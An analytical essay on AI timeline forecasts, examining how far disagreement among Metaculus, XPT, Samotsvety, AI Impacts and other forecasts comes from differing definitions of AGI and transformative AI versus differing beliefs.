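# How much disagreement over AI timelines comes from differing definitions

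## What each forecast asks

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some advanced level, such as matching people at most intellectual work or changing the world economy as steam power did. Researchers, forecasting groups and survey organisations have published dozens of them. Most readers see each forecast as a single year. This is the median date, by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening.

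Forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches or beats humans across most cognitive work, lie decades apart. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich closed his annual State of AI Report with the prediction "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compared that prediction with the 2050 date that a panel of experts had given for AGI in the spring. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast in the second half of 2026 was September 2027 for "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for "general" AI. Some older statistical models give dates after 2100.

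These forecasts are about different events, so we can't tell from their numbers alone whether informed people disagree enormously about any one event, though perhaps they do. Every forecast has a target, the event whose date or probability it is about. A careful forecast also has resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the event has happened. Benaich supplied none for AGI, and Lee doubts that anyone will be able to grade the prediction, although Benaich grades his forecasts every year. Where criteria exist, they range from one about a video game to one about the growth rate of the world economy.

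### The forecasters

Much of the debate draws on four forecasting exercises. Metaculus is the most open of them because anyone can register, enter a forecast and revise it later. The site then combines the forecasts. Each of its two general AI questions has drawn at least about 1,800 forecasters and stays open until it resolves, so the medians keep changing.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) for four months, ending on 31 October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy on short-run questions, and 89 experts in AI and other risks. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for persuasive ones. Only nine AI specialists gave a date for advanced AI.

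Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with strong records in forecasting contests. The research institute Epoch AI asked the team for an update, so it held a meeting, after which eight members submitted numbers in January 2023 (Samotsvety, 2023). Epoch AI wanted the figures for the fourth exercise, a literature review in which its staff collected ten forecasts by other people and rated how much they trusted each one.

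### Lists of tests

Metaculus and the XPT organisers both built targets out of tests that one AI system must pass. The list for weakly general AI in Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) has four items, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a human in conversation, at the level that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award;
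- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

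The list for general AI is harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy on another prediction site, preserves an earlier version:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask hard questions chosen to unmask the machine;
- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions;
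- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject, and 90% on average, in a large question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, at the first attempt.

Both questions require a "unified" system, so a bundle of specialised programs does not count. The system should, for instance, be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question.

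Metaculus has since made its list of requirements for general AI slightly easier to meet. In the February 2026 snapshot in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, the question-answering item requires only a 90% average, with no minimum for each subject. Forecasters kept updating under the same title, so their earlier and later entries have slightly different targets.

The XPT target, "Advanced AI", combines requirements from the two Metaculus questions. It includes the two-hour adversarial Turing test, the broad question answering and the coding problems, but replaces the robot with *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar ranks the XPT target's difficulty between the two Metaculus questions, which assumes that assembling the model car is harder than learning the game. If a laboratory built a robot that could assemble the car but never had the same system learn the game, the XPT target would be met later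 than the Metaculus question ranked as harder.

Samotsvety used a single test with a stronger human opponent. In its forecast, AGI arrives when someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person whose knowledge, both broad and detailed, puts them in the top 5% of the population and who may consult specialists. To pass, the machine must persuade at least half the judges to rate it more human than at least a third of the human participants, who are trying to prove that they are human.

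Samotsvety told its forecasters to read the definition "in spirit" and not literally, because judges might still identify an AI, perhaps by some harmless quirk, long after it had become extremely capable and valuable. This avoids such edge cases, but it leaves each of the eight forecasters to decide what the spirit is. Samotsvety also dates AGI from the moment it is developed, whereas Metaculus dates it from a public description, and a company can keep a finished model to itself for months.

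### The hardest item

When a forecast requires one system to pass several tests, the chance that it passes all of them by a given year is at most the chance that it passes the least likely one. The median date for the whole list is no earlier than the latest median for any single test, and it is usually later. Suppose each of four tests has an even chance of being passed by 2030. The chance of passing all four is also even if a single breakthrough would determine all the results, but it is one in sixteen if the results are independent. Adding a test can make the median date later but never earlier, even when the test has little to do with what the forecaster cares about.

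The weakly general AI question is an example. In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes widely on AI, went through its criteria. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the conversation test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT score, which left only the Atari game. The question requires one unified system, but the newest of these models could very probably handle all three items, so the game is a better explanation for the delay than that requirement. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a post on whybyfire's personal blog, attributes the delay to both. Few laboratories have a reason to make a general-purpose model learn a game from 1984. The SAT item is also a problem, because it is hard to establish that a model trained on much of the internet has seen fewer than ten exams.

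On the general AI list, the two written items, the question set and the coding interview problems, look the most likely to have been met. The question set is the MMLU benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models exceeded XPT participants' expectations on it. The evidence for coding is indirect. In May 2026 the evaluation group METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, far longer than an interview problem takes.

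The model car and the Turing test are more likely to cause delay than the text and coding requirements. A system that does well at text and code may still lack the dexterity to fit small parts together. The Turing test needs organisers, expert judges and two-hour sessions, and the developers must want their model to pass for a person, so a system might have the ability for some time before anybody arranges the demonstration. Metaculus allows for this by also accepting a credible statement from the developers or a vote by a three-person committee, which means the outcome can depend on human judgement as well as on the listed tests.

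### Labour, growth and verdicts

AI Impacts, a research project that surveys machine learning researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a strict condition because it covers every task and requires machines to cost less than human workers as well as outperform them.

The expert panel with the 2050 date forecast a less demanding version of AGI, which does not require robotics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before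 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the panel's medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median date would fall between those years.

Other forecasters define the target by its consequences. Ajeya Cotra, who built one of the best-known timeline models, defines transformative AI (TAI) as software with "at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution". Hadshar notes that Cotra considers HLMI the stricter condition, because machines that only complement human workers could still be transformative.

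After the tournament, the XPT organisers gave participants a numerical definition of TAI, which required inflation-adjusted world output to exceed 115% of its highest level in any earlier full year. An economy growing at 15% a year doubles in about five years, while one growing at 3% takes more than twenty. A rebound from a slump counts only if output rises more than 15% above its earlier peak. The definition does not specify the cause of the growth, and it would exclude an AI that could do all human work but that few firms had yet adopted. The same survey had an AGI question that covered both labour and impact, counting either cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour or an equally profound transformation by some other route.

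Other forecasts are about whether someone will judge that AGI exists. XPT participants estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent machines, would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The organisers didn't have to write a definition, but forecasters had to predict Bostrom's standards and his willingness to make an announcement, as well as the technology. The 2026 panel's question also depends on a judgement, since it resolves when more than half the panellists agree that AGI as defined exists.

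When a forecast depends on a judge's verdict, the choice of judge can move the date by years. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. If a question named Huang instead of Bostrom as judge, there would be a strong case that it had already resolved.

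### Ten forecasts in one table

Epoch AI's January 2023 review put many of these targets under one heading, "TAI/AGI". Five of the review's ten forecasts come from explicit models and five from the judgement of individuals or groups. Eight staff members weighted the models by how likely they thought the assumptions were to be right, and the judgement-based forecasts by how well calibrated they thought the forecasters were.

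| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | | | |
| Biological anchors (Cotra) | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Insights-based model | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
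| Pooled models | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |
| **Judgement** | | | | | |
| AI Impacts survey (2022) | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| Metaculus, general AI (October 2022) | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Ajeya Cotra (2022) | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| Pooled judgement | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

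Epoch AI's staff interpolated several entries by fitting a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to the points each forecaster supplied and reading the missing values off it. The results can be odd. Karnofsky, a researcher and philanthropist, wrote of "more than a 10% chance" by 2036, but his curve shows 24% by 2030 because the staff fitted it only to his figures for 2060 and 2100.

The pooled rows use different rules. For the models, Epoch AI multiplied each probability by its weight and added the results, because it treated each weight as the chance that the model's assumptions hold. For the judgement-based forecasts, it used the geometric mean of odds. It converted each probability to odds (a 60% chance is odds of 1.5), raised the odds to the power of the weight, multiplied the results together and converted the product back to a probability. The five judgement-based figures for 2050 combine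 to odds of about 1.34, which is the 57% in the table.

Epoch AI warns that the pooled result for the models is sensitive to the weights and even more to the pooling method, but near the middle of the range the method matters little. Under the odds rule, the five models would give about 24% by 2050 and 51% by 2100, close to the published 27% and 54%, so the choice of rule does not explain the gap between 2089 and 2045. The weights matter more. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83, which implies roughly a 68% chance by 2100, while a colleague's weight of 0.14 implies about 33%.

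Epoch AI also cautions that the forecasters did not all define TAI or AGI in the same way. But the widest gap in the table, between biological anchors and the models with medians after 2100, corresponds to a difference in modelling method, so differing definitions don't explain the whole spread.

Cotra's biological anchors model starts from the computation that produced intelligence in nature. Her estimates run from about 10^24 operations, based on a human lifetime, to 10^52, based on all of evolution. She then projects when falling hardware costs, better algorithms and bigger budgets will make training runs of that size affordable. Epoch AI calls this an inside view because it extrapolates the known inputs to AI progress.

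Tom Davidson takes an outside view in his work on semi-informative priors, treating AI research as a run of failed trials. The simplest version uses Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 2). Counting one trial a year from 1956, the 64 failures up to 2020 imply a 20% chance of success by 2036. But the rule also implies an absurd 50% chance of success in the field's first year. If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, for instance, the same arithmetic gives about 4% by 2036.

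The definition of AI has little effect on the outside-view calculation. A stricter definition might justify a lower first-year chance of success, but the long timeline comes mainly from the record of failure and from ignoring what current systems can do. If stricter definitions explained the later dates in the table, HLMI would have the latest date, because its definition is the most demanding. But the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put HLMI at 2059, decades earlier than the outside-view models' dates for AI.

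Different targets account for some of the rest. The whole brain emulation model estimates when a human brain could be simulated in detail, which other routes to TAI don't require. Cotra's personal median of 2040 is twelve years earlier than her model's 2052, partly because she had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative. Among the judgement-based forecasts, the two whose targets are defined by tests, Metaculus and Samotsvety, have medians of 2039 and 2043, well before the survey's 2059 for machines that do every task, as one would expect if the wording mattered. Yet Cotra and Karnofsky both forecast transformative AI, and their forecasts are twenty years apart, almost the full range of the judgement-based medians. Both the forecasters and the targets change from row to row, so the table cannot separate their effects. Separating them would require the same people to forecast more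 than one target.

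## How far the date moves when the target changes

The XPT came close to running that experiment. Over a few months, its participants forecast several versions of advanced AI, and their answers depended heavily on the version. The superforecasters' median date for Advanced AI, defined by the list of four tests, was 2060. They gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 74.8% chance that he would do so by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 3.8% chance of TAI, meaning a year of growth above 15%. Hadshar gives the results for three groups, shown here with the number of respondents in brackets.

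| Target | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tournament** | | | |
| Advanced AI, median date | 2060 (32–34) | 2046 (23–24) | 2046 (9) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% (27–32) | 45.5% (12–15) | 46% (5) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% (27–32) | 85% (12–15) | 87% (5) |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 | 2.75% (34) | 16.9% (10) | 25% (5) |
| **Later survey** | | | |
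| AGI by 2070 | 13% (78) | 25% (59) | 20% (23) |
| TAI by 2070 | 3.8% (78) | 16% (58) | 15% (23) |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 | 3% (78) | 10% (58) | 5% (23) |

The superforecasters thought Advanced AI more likely than not by 2070. A straight line between their two figures for Bostrom's verdict gives about 42% for that year, compared with their 13% for AGI and 3.8% for TAI. Their median date is 2060 for Advanced AI and roughly 2077 for Bostrom's verdict, while explosive growth has no median date this century. The experts' answers come in the same order but are less spread out. Their median date is 2046 for Advanced AI and about 2056 for Bostrom's verdict, and they gave AGI and TAI much higher chances than the superforecasters did.

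Some of the drop may come from the change of setting. In the tournament, people worked in teams and were rewarded for accuracy. Because the real outcome is decades away, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters on how well they predict other skilled forecasters' answers. The survey had no teamwork and no reward for accuracy. It also ran later, from November 2022 to February 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period, but this probably didn't cause the survey's low probabilities, because an impressive new chatbot should have raised them.

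The organisers asked the growth question both times, so it gives a rough check on whether the setting affected the answers. The superforecasters' median hardly changed, although a figure under 3% had little room to fall. The setting alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between 42% for Bostrom's verdict and 13% for AGI. The AI specialists' median fell from 25% to 5%, so the setting may have affected their answers. But only five of them had answered in the tournament, so the fall may instead reflect who took part.

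Hadshar also derived a less direct forecast by putting some of the superforecasters' tournament answers into Cotra's biological anchors model. This gave a chance of about 35% that the computation needed for TAI would be affordable by 2070, nine times the 3.8% that superforecasters gave when the survey asked about TAI itself. The calculation keeps Cotra's estimate of how much computation TAI needs, which many superforecasters may reject. A company could also afford the computation years before the world economy grew by 15%, and that growth might never happen.

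### The two Metaculus questions

On 31 October 2022, the day the XPT closed, the median Metaculus forecasts were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI. In late October 2026, the medians were 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030. The gap between the two forecasts had shrunk from about 12 years to about three.

Almost all of that change came from the harder target, whose median moved ten years earlier. The median for weakly general AI has stayed within a narrow range. It was 2 May 2027 in a July 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). According to Metaculus, it had moved to 23 June 2028 by June 2026, before moving earlier again. The Atari item can keep the date from moving earlier even in a year of rapid progress on everything else.

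The gap has narrowed in years, but not as a ratio of waiting times. In October 2022 the wait for general AI was about three times the wait for weakly general AI, roughly 18 years against six. Four years later it was between four and five times as long, about four years against ten months. So the waiting times don't support the idea that forecasters now see the two lists as nearly the same achievement. The ratio grows as the nearer date approaches even if nobody changes a forecast, and it would have reached about eight had both medians stayed where they were in 2022. Someone planning for the next few years can worry less than in 2022 about which list a forecast uses, mainly because both dates are now close.

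The forecast date for the harder target has kept changing. By early December 2026, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030. If the forecast for weakly general AI was still September 2027, the two dates were a little over two and a half years apart.

The crowds answering the two Metaculus questions overlap but are not identical, so the comparison does not hold the forecasters entirely fixed. Answers to related questions can also be inconsistent. On another Metaculus question, about how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will arrive, the median of 357 forecasters is 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030. Taken at face value, this puts superintelligence ten months before the larger crowd's October median for general AI, a system that can assemble a model car and pass three other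 tests. Medians don't add up exactly, though, and the long tail of late answers would push the combined date back somewhat.

### Targets that move within one source

A forecaster's target can also change between forecasts. In 2020, Cotra's median for TAI was 2050, and in 2022 it was 2040. She had first pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. Two years later, she thought automating most machine learning research would be enough. If building an AI scientist would otherwise take ten years, automated AI developers that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year, so the harder milestone would soon follow the easier one.

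Her formal definition of TAI stayed the same, but she lowered the level of ability she thought would meet it, so the change is partly a new belief about how AI progress works. She listed this change first among her reasons, which were in rough order of importance. Its share of the ten years can't be separated out because it also strengthened another of her reasons. An AI that only has to speed up AI research may not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does, so kinds of training that use less compute might be enough.

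At least one large error in the 2020 model was unrelated to how it defined its target. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes much of the model's error to its estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation a task needs. Cotra's model assumed 30% a year, but the actual rate was about 200%. She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

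The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes separate dates for a series of milestones:

- Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
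- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI that matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work, which is what the group means by "AGI".
- Superintelligence: AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In November 2026 the group's dates for the second and third milestones were very close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Widening the target from one field of work to all white-collar work might move their date by only months, whereas the choice of target moved the XPT superforecasters' date by decades. The two groups compared different pairs of targets, but they also seem to disagree about what happens between milestones. The gap will be short if automated researchers greatly speed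 up AI progress, but it could last years if each new ability needs its own slow research effort.

The group's dates for a single milestone have moved much further. When it rebuilt its model in December 2025, its date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new milestone, Automated Coder, was if anything slightly easier than the one it replaced, so the definition can't explain the later date. The group attributed much of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated.

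The dates then moved earlier again. By April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) list four reasons, and one of them looks like a change of target. The group's model dates the milestone by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. After seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he reduced that to one year. He also estimated that task length was doubling every four months. At that steady rate, cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months, of the total change of roughly a year and a half. The rest came from new data and a faster estimated trend.

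The group also changed the conditions on its forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives dates that assume development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". The group's earlier documentation implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters assumed that none would happen. The November dates also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments paused AI development in 2027, every milestone could arrive late without proving these forecasts wrong. The Metaculus questions have no such condition, so their forecasters have to allow for a pause. Their dates should therefore be somewhat later, even if they hold the same view of the technology.

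New evidence moved the dates sharply between August and November, when the condition was more or less settled. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought 2027 was likely. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with most of the acceleration due to AI itself.

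### Nearly the same target in different words

These targets all differ in substance, if only slightly, but the AI Impacts survey includes two that should hardly differ at all, HLMI and full automation of labour (FAOL). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and randomly assigned which questions each person answered. The HLMI results come from 1,714 people and the FAOL results from 774. Because assignment was random, the two groups should hold much the same beliefs on average, so a large difference in their answers should come from the questions.

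HLMI requires machines to outperform human workers at every task, and FAOL requires the same in every occupation. Both questions included instructions to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or perhaps one complex task. Once machines outperform people at every task, they should also outperform them in every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

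The surveyed researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. Earlier waves of the survey had a similar gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 respondents in 2016 put FAOL 122 years away.

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
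| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so FAOL respondents may have allowed for wars or other disasters. That would explain a 69-year gap only if they thought such disasters very likely. Some may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and imagined firms actually replacing their staff. The word "occupation" may also have made respondents think of physical work when "task" did not.

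Before giving a date, the FAOL respondents also estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard-to-automate job just before answering could easily lead someone to give a later date. Their examples are some evidence against the idea that they were mainly thinking of physical work. The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners and technicians with 56. Many of these AI researchers apparently expected work like their own to be among the last that machines could do.

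The year 2116 is also imprecise because of how the survey collected answers. About half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers. For those respondents, anything after about 2073 depends on the shape of the curve. But the answers to the two questions differ well before then, with a 10% chance by 2027 for HLMI and by 2037 for FAOL.

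The other half of the respondents received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied the years. For the same target, HLMI, they put a 50% chance 17 years from 2023, in 2040, while people who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, which produced the much-quoted date of 2047.

In the XPT's later survey, superforecasters gave TAI, defined as a year of growth above 15%, a 3.8% chance by 2070, but gave growth above 15% only a 3% chance by 2100. The event is the same and the second question allows thirty more years, so the second probability should be at least as high. Assuming the same 78 people answered both questions, the use of medians can't explain the inconsistency, because if each person had given 2100 at least as high a chance as 2070, the group's median would have been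 at least as high too. The gap was larger among the experts, who gave 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100, and larger still among the AI specialists, who gave 15% and 5%.

The label may explain the difference. One question asked about "transformative AI" and then defined it, while the other asked only about world output. People who read the first may have forecast impressive AI and paid less attention to the growth threshold. Forecasts of AGI also differed between two questions. About 26% of superforecasters gave it at least an even chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years, meaning by the end of 2072. Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't plausibly explain these gaps.

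Small probabilities may be especially sensitive to how a question is worded. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes a 2023 survey in which the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when answering in percentages. When the question asked for odds of one in some number and gave examples of rare events, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Those examples are a much stronger nudge than anything in the XPT survey, and extinction is a different subject. But the superforecasters also answered in percentages, and their figures for explosive growth are only a few per cent, so the exact size of those figures deserves little weight. Their judgment that Advanced AI is more likely than explosive growth is much more reliable, since it would take an enormous wording effect to turn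 3.8% into more than 50%.

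## How much disagreement remains on one target

In the XPT, superforecasters and experts answered the same question about Advanced AI and stopped updating their forecasts on the same day. The superforecasters gave 2060 and the AI specialists gave 2046, so differing definitions explain none of the 14-year gap. Only nine specialists answered, but the larger group of experts from all fields also gave 2046.

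Both groups were very unsure when Advanced AI would arrive. Hadshar gives 90% ranges of 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters and 2029 to 2100 for the specialists. The ranges mostly overlap, but only the specialists' range includes years before 2035. The typical superforecaster gave only about a 5% chance of Advanced AI by then.

The specialists' dates spread further apart during the tournament's four months of discussion. Their standard deviation rose by 35%, while that of the superforecasters' dates fell by 38%. Much of the argument in the teams' written rationales was about scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models as developers add computing power and data. Forecasters with early dates expected the pattern to continue, while those with late dates thought AI would need new breakthroughs. More debate might have narrowed the gap. In a comment on a later post about superforecasters,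 one participant recalled that "barely any arguing happened" in their subgroup.

Samotsvety's eight forecasters also shared a definition. Six of their median dates for AGI fall between 2034 and 2039, and the other two are 2050 and 2060. Some of this 26-year range could come from different readings of the definition, because Samotsvety told people to read it in spirit. The medians also don't show all the disagreement. The forecaster with the earliest median, 2034, gave AGI a 78% chance by 2100, while one with a median of 2039 gave it 93%. The first forecaster expected AGI soon if it came at all, but thought a catastrophe might prevent it.

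### Thirty-two years apart

When the forecasters and the target both differ, it is sometimes possible to put limits on how much each contributes. On 31 October 2022 the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 2028, and the XPT superforecasters' median for Advanced AI was 2060. Nobody asked the Metaculus crowd about the XPT target, so call the year it would have given *M*. The 32-year gap then has two parts:

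- *M* − 2028 is the effect of changing the target while keeping the Metaculus crowd.
- 2060 − *M* is the effect of changing the forecasters while keeping the XPT target.

Hadshar ranks the XPT target as harder than weakly general AI and easier than general AI, which the Metaculus crowd put at 2040. If the crowd would have agreed with this ranking, *M* lies between 2028 and 2040. The difference in targets then explains at most 12 of the 32 years, and different beliefs explain at least 20. By the same calculation, different beliefs explain at least six of the 18 years for the XPT's experts.

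The ranking is the weak point, because the XPT list includes *Montezuma's Revenge* and the general AI list does not. *M* could therefore be later than 2040, though probably not much later. The weakly general list also includes the game, and the crowd gave that whole list an even chance by 2028. It must have given the game alone at least an even chance by then, and presumably a much higher one by 2040. However, the XPT requires the same system to pass the harder tests and learn the game, which a laboratory might not bother to arrange. If that pushed *M* to 2045, beliefs would still account for 15 years. The game has since proved a persistent obstacle, but this calculation depends only on what people expected in 2022.

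The probabilities for the near future also differ widely. In Epoch AI's table, the Metaculus crowd gave general AI a 29% chance of arriving by 2030. The superforecasters gave Advanced AI, supposedly the easier target, about a 5% chance of arriving by 2035.

Samotsvety, a different group of forecasters, gave eight medians with a mean of 2041, 19 years before the superforecasters' date. Samotsvety's target is arguably no easier than the XPT's, because although it omits the game and the coding problems, the machine faces a stronger human opponent.

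OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, between the two exercises, so Samotsvety's forecasters had seen evidence that the XPT's had not. But Samotsvety expected AI sooner than the XPT superforecasters did even before the release. In September 2022, Samotsvety gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years, using a definition that XPT superforecasters later treated as much harder to meet than Advanced AI. Drawing a straight line between the dates by which the superforecasters gave Advanced AI a 5% and a 50% chance implies about an 18% chance by 2042. Samotsvety therefore gave the harder target nearly twice the chance implied for the easier one.

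Selection is harder to rule out. Samotsvety acknowledges that members who consider AI important may have been more likely to take part. Five of the 11 forecasters in its September results had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk, before they joined the team. Those five gave AGI a 26% chance within 20 years, not far below the full group's 32%. This is only a partial test, because five people is a small sample and an interest in AI may also have influenced who joined Samotsvety.

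It isn't obvious which group deserves more trust. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* favours the XPT for its larger sample and rewards for accuracy, but guesses that Samotsvety's members had thought about AI for longer and had more technical expertise.

### Several groups on one definition of AGI

The September forecast belongs to a useful set of forecasts, made by several groups within about eight months using almost the same definition. It came from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) offered up to $1.5 million for work that changed the fund's views on AI. They counted AGI as developed once AI had transformed the world as profoundly as it would if it could do any job a person can for $25 an hour or less.

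The XPT's later survey repeated the main wording with two small differences. It left out the $25 and a clause under which human extinction automatically counts as a sufficient transformation.

Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, asked them about AGI by the start of 2043, 2070 and 2100. The Future Fund's own questions use the same years, and Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, says the fund started the project. Good Judgment's forecasters therefore almost certainly used the fund's definition of AGI.

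| Forecasters | When | AGI within about 20 years | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Beckstead | September 2022 | 20% | | 60% |
| Samotsvety | September 2022 | 32% | | 73% |
| XPT superforecasters, later survey | November 2022 to February 2023 | | 13% | |
| XPT experts, later survey | November 2022 to February 2023 | | 25% | |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | May 2023 | 12% | 40% | 60% |

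The 13% and 40% forecasts are for the same year and come from the same kind of forecaster. The XPT recruited superforecasters with records in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, so some people may have contributed to both.

The procedures differed, though. The XPT's later survey involved no teamwork. Good Judgment's forecasters began alone, then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another. They made their last updates in May 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

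A related question gives some idea of how much this mattered. Good Judgment also asked whether it would be possible and affordable by 2070 to build what Carlsmith calls APS systems, meaning AI with advanced capabilities that makes plans and understands its own strategic position. The median rose from 67.5% in the first round to 80% in the last, roughly doubling the odds. The same change in odds would raise the XPT's 13% to only about 23%, leaving a large part of the gap to 40%. The rest could be due to selection, since Good Judgment recruited for a project on AI and counted ten of its first 21 reviewers as AI experts.

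Good Judgment's forecasts also allow a direct comparison between changing the target and changing the forecasters. Its forecasters gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 and a 40% chance of AGI, a sixfold difference in odds. For the same AGI definition, the XPT's superforecasters gave a 13% chance, so changing the forecasters lowers the odds by a factor of four and a half. Carlsmith notes that the 80% and 40% are compatible because the thresholds differ, but he leaves open whether that difference justifies so large a gap.

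The individual forecasts vary even more. In the first round, the 21 reviewers' probabilities for APS systems by 2070 ranged from 5% to 91.5%. Nine gave at least 80%, and seven gave less than 50%. The reviewers may have understood "strategic awareness" differently, and one gave separate forecasts for two readings of it, which Carlsmith averaged. But the reviewers' readings would have to differ greatly to explain a range this wide.

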